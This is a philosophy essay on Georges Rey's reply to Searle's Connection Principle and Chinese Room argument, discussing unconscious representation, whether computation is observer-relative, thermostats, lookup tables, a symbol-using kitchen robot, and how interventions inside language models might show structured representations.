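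In *Telling more than we can know*, Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments in which people were wrong about why they had done something. In one, passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best, and they chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it. In another experiment, people memorized word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" and were later asked to name a detergent. Memorizing such pairs raised the frequency of the target answers, in this case Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. People explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

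The detergent experiment is the more useful one for Rey, because the effect depends on what the words mean. But the participants had consciously learned "ocean" and "moon", and they consciously thought of Tide. They just didn't notice that the words had led them to it. Searle can treat this as a causal link between states that either are conscious or easily could be, with no further unconscious thought in between. He cites the paper himself, as evidence that people know their own conscious states rather badly.

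James Lackner and Merrill Garrett, in *Resolving ambiguity* (1973), come closer to finding unconscious content. Their participants heard different speech in each ear through headphones, and paraphrased ambiguous sentences from the ear they were attending to. "The spy put out the torch", for instance, can mean that he extinguished it or placed it outside. A sentence in the other ear favoured one of the two readings. The paraphrases tended to follow that reading, although participants could report only superficial features of the unattended speech, such as whether the voice was male or female. Apparently their brains had processed some of the meaning of the unattended words.

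Searle would probably put the unattended speech at the edge of consciousness, like the feel of a shirt on one's neck. The psychologist Daniel Holender gave this kind of reading some support in a 1986 review, concluding that two-channel listening experiments can't rule out that participants consciously identified the words at the time. Even if they didn't, they could have become conscious of the words by switching their attention, so the states were at most shallowly unconscious.

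Block interprets the experiment differently. He asks how Searle knows that people had no experience of understanding the unattended speech. Perhaps one part of the mind had an experience that was unavailable to the parts responsible for reasoning and reporting. The same might be true of rules of grammar, in which case they would not be unconscious. There is no evidence for this, and Searle would reject the idea that part of a mind could be conscious on its own, since he takes a whole person to be either conscious or not. But he can't use people's inability to report a state as proof that it is unconscious, particularly since he stresses how unreliable such reports are.

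Researchers still disagree about whether people perceive things unconsciously. Jacob Berger wrote in 2014 that there was a growing consensus in philosophy, psychology and neuroscience that mental states often occur outside consciousness. Ian Phillips has since challenged the best-known example, blindsight. People with this condition have damage to the primary visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but they do far better than chance when asked to guess what is there. In *Blindsight is qualitatively degraded conscious vision* (2021), Phillips argues that they have poor and abnormal conscious experiences and are too cautious to call this seeing. Matthias Michel responds to arguments of this type in *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* (2022). He argues that a person can be conscious of something about a stimulus without being conscious of the feature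 the task is about.

The Connection Principle would survive whether or not Phillips is right that blindsight is conscious. If he is wrong, Searle can treat blindsight as another blockage, because people often see shapes and movements consciously.

Rock's theory of perception is more of a threat to Searle's view, because it posits steps that nobody seems able to become aware of. Rock thought that perception resembles reasoning. An object's size is roughly its distance multiplied by the angle it takes up in the visual field, measured in radians. A post that takes up one degree is about 17 centimetres tall if it is 10 metres away and 35 if it is 20 metres away. The visual system therefore has to take distance into account to get size right, and a mistake about distance should produce a mistake about size, as in the Ponzo illusion. The afterimage of a bright light also looks larger against a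 far wall than against a nearby page, although the patch on the retina stays the same size. We experience the distance and the size, but we don't experience any calculating, however hard we attend.

Searle can accept all of these results and still deny that any inference took place. He says that what looks like psychology in such cases is sometimes better understood as "speculative neurophysiology". This seems reasonable for the multiplication, since a slide rule also multiplies without following a rule in Searle's sense. It is less satisfying for the quantities that go into the calculation. Converging lines and differences between the two eyes' images are very different cues, but both can affect perceived size as distance should, which is some reason to think that a brain state represents distance itself. Searle's best reply is that viewers are usually conscious of the distance, so even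 this state would not be deeply unconscious.

He can't make the same reply about grammar. The linguists Elan Dresher and Norbert Hornstein offer four examples in their 1990 commentary, with asterisks on the ones that English speakers reject:

- The men like each other.
- \*Each other like the men.
- The men expect each other to win.
- \*The men expect Mary to kiss each other.

Linguists in Chomsky's tradition proposed that, roughly, "each other" has to refer back to something higher in the structure of the sentence, and within the smallest clause that has a subject other than "each other" itself. In the last of the four examples, that clause is "Mary to kiss each other", and the men are outside it. The linguists proposed a rule about structure because a simpler rule fails on other sentences. The simpler rule is that "each other" refers back to the nearest noun before it, which has to be plural.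 It fits all four examples, but not "The friends of the men like each other", where the nearest noun is "men" and "each other" refers to the friends.

Few speakers could state this rule, and none notice themselves applying it. If it is in their heads, it is deep unconscious in Searle's sense. Searle also asks what makes one formulation of a rule the one a speaker follows. The sentence about the friends partly answers this, because it rules out a formulation that looked equally good. Evidence from sentences alone can't distinguish rules that give the same result for every sentence, but Clark notes that response times and the effects of brain damage may rule out more candidates.

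Searle would attribute all this to an innate mechanism that follows no rules. Chomsky replied that we could dismiss quantum theory and molecular biology in the same way, by saying that unknown properties of unknown mechanisms explain everything. This is a good reason to keep the linguists' principles when nobody has an alternative. But the principles could accurately describe how the brain is organized even if the brain doesn't represent them.

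The philosopher Dan Lloyd argues in *Commentary on "Searle and the 'Deep Unconscious'"* (1996) that showing there are deep unconscious representations requires a theory of content that doesn't depend on awareness. Without one, what the linguists have found may be only a mechanism or a disposition. Lloyd thinks such a theory would have a drawback. If content depends partly on a person's surroundings, while consciousness depends only on the brain, then what a thought is about could differ from what the thinker is conscious of. Rey can limit this drawback by giving outside causes a small role, as he did in his later work. But he must then rely mostly on structure in the case of a rule of grammar, and the linguistic evidence doesn't yet show whether that structure represents the rule or simply works in accordance with it.

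## What Rey's reply means for computers

The Connection Principle implies that a computer that could never be conscious has no beliefs or desires, no matter how well it behaves. Showing that the principle is false would remove this objection, but it wouldn't show that any computer has a belief. A pocket calculator, for example, might fail to believe that seven and five make twelve for a different reason.

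Searle's two other reasons were the Chinese Room argument and the claim that nothing is a computer except relative to an observer. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* he calls the second "a different argument from the Chinese Room Argument". Neither has the Connection Principle as a premise, so Rey needs a separate answer to each. Searle also thought that neglecting consciousness was a bigger mistake than overestimating the computer metaphor, as he wrote at the end of the abstract of his 1990 article, which Harnad (1990) circulated to possible commentators in *Searle on Consciousness*.

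In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle says that only a machine could think, and he counts brains as machines. He argues against what he calls Strong AI, the view that running the right program is enough for having a mind.

### The Chinese Room

Searle imagines himself in a room with a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he doesn't know. He uses the book to choose which characters to send back, identifying them only by their shapes, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He doesn't understand any Chinese, yet he is doing everything that a computer does when it runs a program. Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding. His more general argument is that programs deal only with the form of symbols, that minds have contents, and that form alone isn't enough for content.

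Rey responded to Searle's Chinese room argument in *What's really going on in Searle's "Chinese room"* (1986). He thought the argument "has commanded more respect than it deserves", a remark Hauser quotes with approval in *Searle's Chinese Box* (1997). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Rey combined two replies that other critics often gave separately.

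The first objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only the system's central processor. The whole system could understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a brain can understand Chinese even though no single neuron does. Searle answered that he could memorize the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Ned Block and David Cole replied that the result would be more like two people in one head. If someone asked in Chinese what he had eaten for breakfast, the answer would not be Searle's, and he wouldn't know what it meant. His ignorance is therefore poor evidence about whether the system understands Chinese, but this gives us no reason to think that it does.

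Rey's second reply does more to supply one. He points out that an isolated room is not functionally equivalent to a Chinese speaker, who can see hamburgers, order them and eat them. If the program controlled a robot with cameras and limbs, its symbols could have the kind of causal links to things that Stampe and Fodor thought could give a symbol its content. Searle replied that the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more meaningless digits. Fodor objected that even if a causal link that runs through a man with a rule book is the wrong kind, it doesn't follow that every causal link is.

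Searle agreed that it would be reasonable to credit a humanlike robot with understanding, but only until we found out that it was running a program. Rey thinks that finding out how the robot works could strengthen the case that it understands. In "Searle's Misunderstandings of Functionalism and Strong AI" (2002), he defends a version of functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is what it does in a system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rey complains that Searle confuses this view with behaviourism, on which only inputs and outputs matter. In Rey's version, what happens in between matters too, so passing the Turing Test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human being in conversation, isn't enough to show that the machine thinks.

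Rey also answers the argument about form. Symbols described by their form alone may still have meanings, he says; "it's just that the semantics is not involved in the specification". The philosopher David Chalmers parodied Searle's reasoning by arguing that recipes are purely formal and form isn't enough for crumbliness, so nobody can make a crumbly cake by following a recipe. Rey can agree with Searle that a program, considered only as a set of instructions, doesn't guarantee any content. He thinks the content comes from how the running system is organized and connected to the world.

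### Is anything really a computer?

Searle's other argument threatens Rey's view more directly, because Rey believes the brain contains symbols. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle contrasts computers with carburettors. A carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, so nobody could make one out of pigeons. But a computer can be made of almost anything that we can treat as ones and zeros, and Block had described one that used cats, mice and cheese. Searle concludes that something is a "1" only if somebody treats it as a "1", so being a "1" is not a physical property like mass. He thinks that if we look long enough, we can find a pattern in the molecules of a wall that matches the structure of the word processor WordStar.

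Searle admits that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. His deeper point is that an electronic circuit computes only because we interpret it as computing. In the same way, natural objects shaped like chairs would not function as chairs until somebody sat on them or regarded them as seats. Unlike the computer on your desk, which you use, the brain has no user inside it, so Searle infers that the language of thought hypothesis is incoherent, not merely false.

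Rey replies that a property can be absent from physics without depending on an observer. Physicists don't define being a predator, for example, but there were predators long before anyone was there to classify them. He adds that running a program takes more than a matching pattern. The states have to cause one another, and it must be true that a different input would have led to a different result. When you press "delete" in WordStar, a letter disappears, but nothing about the wall would have made its molecules move in the corresponding way if somebody had pressed a different key.

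Clark adds that we can discover which program a system is running. His example is a part of the visual system that works out an object's shape from its shading. Many algorithms could do this. They differ in which problems take longest and in what goes wrong when something breaks, so researchers can find out which one the brain uses.

Multiplication is an easier example. Suppose two sealed boxes both give 48 when you enter 6 and 8. One adds 6 repeatedly, and the other looks up the answer in a stored table. The first takes about ten times as long to multiply 6 by 80 as to multiply 6 by 8, while the second takes about the same time for both. If one cell of the table fails, the second box gets one product wrong, but a fault in the adder may spoil nearly every answer the first box gives. These differences exist whatever anyone thinks the boxes are doing.

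Searle discusses evidence from reaction times in the lecture and is unconvinced. He thinks that working out shape from shading is no more a computation than a nail's moving a certain distance into a board. He adds that a word processor simulates a typewriter, but nobody would explain a typewriter by saying that it runs a word-processing program. The typewriter example seems to help Clark, however, because a typewriter has no memory to search and can't move a paragraph, so Clark's tests would quickly show that it works differently.

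Searle could accept that the two boxes contain different patterns and still say that only their physics causes anything. Hobbs found this incomprehensible. He says that rules on paper do nothing, but rules implemented in electronics have effects, just as intentions have effects when neurons implement them. In most programs of the relevant kind, "The rules really are there in the data structures". If a programmer has stored a rule in a computer that consults it, we can find both the rule and the consulting, whereas linguists have to infer a rule of grammar from what people say.

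I think these replies show that running a program is a matter of fact, but they don't show what the program's symbols mean. For example, an electronic gate whose output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high computes "and" if high voltage stands for 1, but "or" if high voltage stands for 0. We can't find out which interpretation is correct by measuring response times. Clark accepts a limitation of this kind. He allows that Searle may be right to connect aspects with a conscious point of view, and claims only that psychologists can do without aspects as long as there is a fact about which algorithm the brain uses. Rey wants to show more, because he thinks unconscious states have aspects too.

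### Three machines

In the 2002 chapter, Rey sketches a system he calls a "modest mind". It perceives things, makes deductive and inductive inferences, and decides what to do based on its goals and its representations of the world. It handles a natural language by translating it into and out of its own internal symbols. Rey argues that we would have to explain such a system's behaviour in the same terms as a Chinese speaker's. He offers it as an example of a machine that would have thoughts, though simpler machines might have them too. Together with the account of causes and structure above, the example suggests three questions to ask about a machine. Do its internal states have the right causal relations to the things they are supposed to be about? Do those states have parts that the machine reuses in other states? And do we need to mention what the states are about to explain what the machine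 does? The verdicts below are inferences from Rey's view.

Rey has no reason to say that an old-fashioned thermostat believes the room is cold. Such a thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools, until it closes a switch and turns on the heating. The bend depends reliably on the temperature, so on a simple causal theory it might count as representing the temperature, as tree rings represent age. But the bend has no parts that recur in other representations, and the thermostat draws no conclusions from it. The bending also explains everything the thermostat does.

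The second machine is a lookup table that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of up to a hundred words. Nobody could build it, because with 10,000 words to choose from at each place, there are 10<sup>400</sup> strings of that length, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Philosophers call such a machine Blockhead, after Ned Block, and *Four Challenges to Functionalism* discusses it with the Chinese Room as something that resembles us functionally in some way but seems very unlike us psychologically. It would pass a short Turing Test, but it has no state concerning milk that plays a part in all its replies about milk. Altering one entry would change only one reply. Rey can therefore deny that it thinks without appealing to consciousness.

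If the book in Searle's room is just a list of questions and answers, Rey agrees that nothing in the room understands Chinese. But if the book contains a program for reasoning, the man in the room will spend most of his time on intermediate symbols that nobody outside ever sees, and Rey thinks these symbols are what matter.

The third machine is a kitchen robot that reasons with structured symbols. It stores IN(MILK, FRIDGE), along with a rule that food in a fridge will spoil if the fridge is off. Its camera detects that the fridge's light has gone out, and it infers that the fridge is off and the milk will spoil. One of its goals is to keep food fresh, so it moves the milk to a cool cellar. The symbol MILK occurs in the stored fact, the conclusion and the plan, and the robot's camera and arm connect it to actual milk. A programmer chose the word "MILK", but the robot would behave the same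 way if the symbol were "G0047", so whatever content the symbol has for the robot doesn't come from its English label. The robot falls well short of the modest mind, but it has the right sort of organization. Rey can therefore credit it with simple contents without first asking whether it could be conscious.

Even philosophers who share Rey's general approach could disagree about this robot. Dretske thought that a state has genuine content only if natural selection or learning gave it its function. He would deny that symbols installed by a programmer have genuine content. A robot that had learned to recognize milk for itself might meet his condition, even if it were now identical to a robot that had not.

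If we remove the camera and the arm and run the program on a desk, it has lost something important by the standard of Rey's 1986 paper. His later views make this less clear. In the interview with Filosofisk supplement, he suggests that we generate the concept of a triangle internally and that roughly triangular shapes only evoke it, since no perfect triangle exists. If human concepts can get most of their content from inside, perhaps a machine's can too. But the program's few facts and rules would fit fish in a tank as well as they fit milk. Fish die if the pump is off, the goal is to keep them alive, and the plan is to move them to a pond. The program would need many more beliefs, or some contact with a kitchen, to be reasoning about milk in particular.

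### Is the dispute about words?

Searle and Rey might agree on every detail of how the robot works and still disagree about whether it has intentional states, so they may only be disagreeing about a word. Block doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether deep unconscious states count as mental, as long as they are representations. Strawson similarly distinguishes representations from intentional states. He allows that even a thermostat or a robot that collects blue cubes has representations, but he thinks intentional states require experience. In *Consciousness & intentionality (and terminology)*, he says that much of the disagreement concerns "the best way to put things".

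Strawson argues that if a person in dreamless sleep has states with real mental content, then robots and pocket calculators can have them as well, and he doesn't think the Connection Principle can exclude them. He therefore denies that either the sleeper or the machines have such content. Fodor drew the opposite conclusion in an email that Strawson quotes. He saw no need for a difference between a robot's thinking that it is raining and his own thinking so, because his thought is about rain whether or not he is aware of having it. Searle wants to attribute such content to the sleeper but not to the robot, which is much harder to defend.

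Cognitive scientists also cannot escape Searle's argument by dropping the word "mental" and keeping "representation". Block points out that the argument applies equally to representations. If only a link to consciousness could make a state present something as water and not as H2O, then no deep unconscious state could *represent* it as water either. Rey's reply bears on the substantive question of whether anything other than a link to consciousness could make this difference.

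Once that question is settled, there may be little left to argue about. Hobbs thinks calling a state's intentionality intrinsic adds nothing to our explanations, so the issue is "not very important" for cognitive science. Rey has a further reason to reject Strawson's division, because he doubts that humans have the extra ingredient the robot supposedly lacks.

### Language models

Rey's 1986 and 2002 papers well predate today's large language models, so what follows is an inference from his view. Training a language model on huge amounts of text adjusts the numbers in a network. Nobody writes in a symbol like MILK, so researchers have to find out after training whether the network contains anything like reusable parts.

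Asking a model whether it understands language is not a good way to find out, because a lookup table could give either answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ChatGPT's answer in 2024 was that it understood English words. Its answer to a later question about Searle was that it didn't truly understand meaning.

A better test would be to change something inside the model. Suppose researchers altered a state that seemed to represent the Eiffel Tower as being in Paris, and the model's output began to place the tower in Rome. If its advice to visitors also changed to include a flight to Italy and lunch near the Colosseum, the altered state would be contributing to many different inferences. That would be evidence of the kind of structure Rey's view requires, whether or not the model was conscious. If only the one sentence changed, the model would look more like the lookup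 table.

It would not be enough to show that the state was about the Eiffel Tower. A model trained only on text is causally connected to the tower through what people have written. On some causal theories, this may be sufficient. Devitt's account of names, for example, allows a chain of uses to connect a speaker with something the speaker has never seen, which is the only way any of us is connected to Cleopatra.
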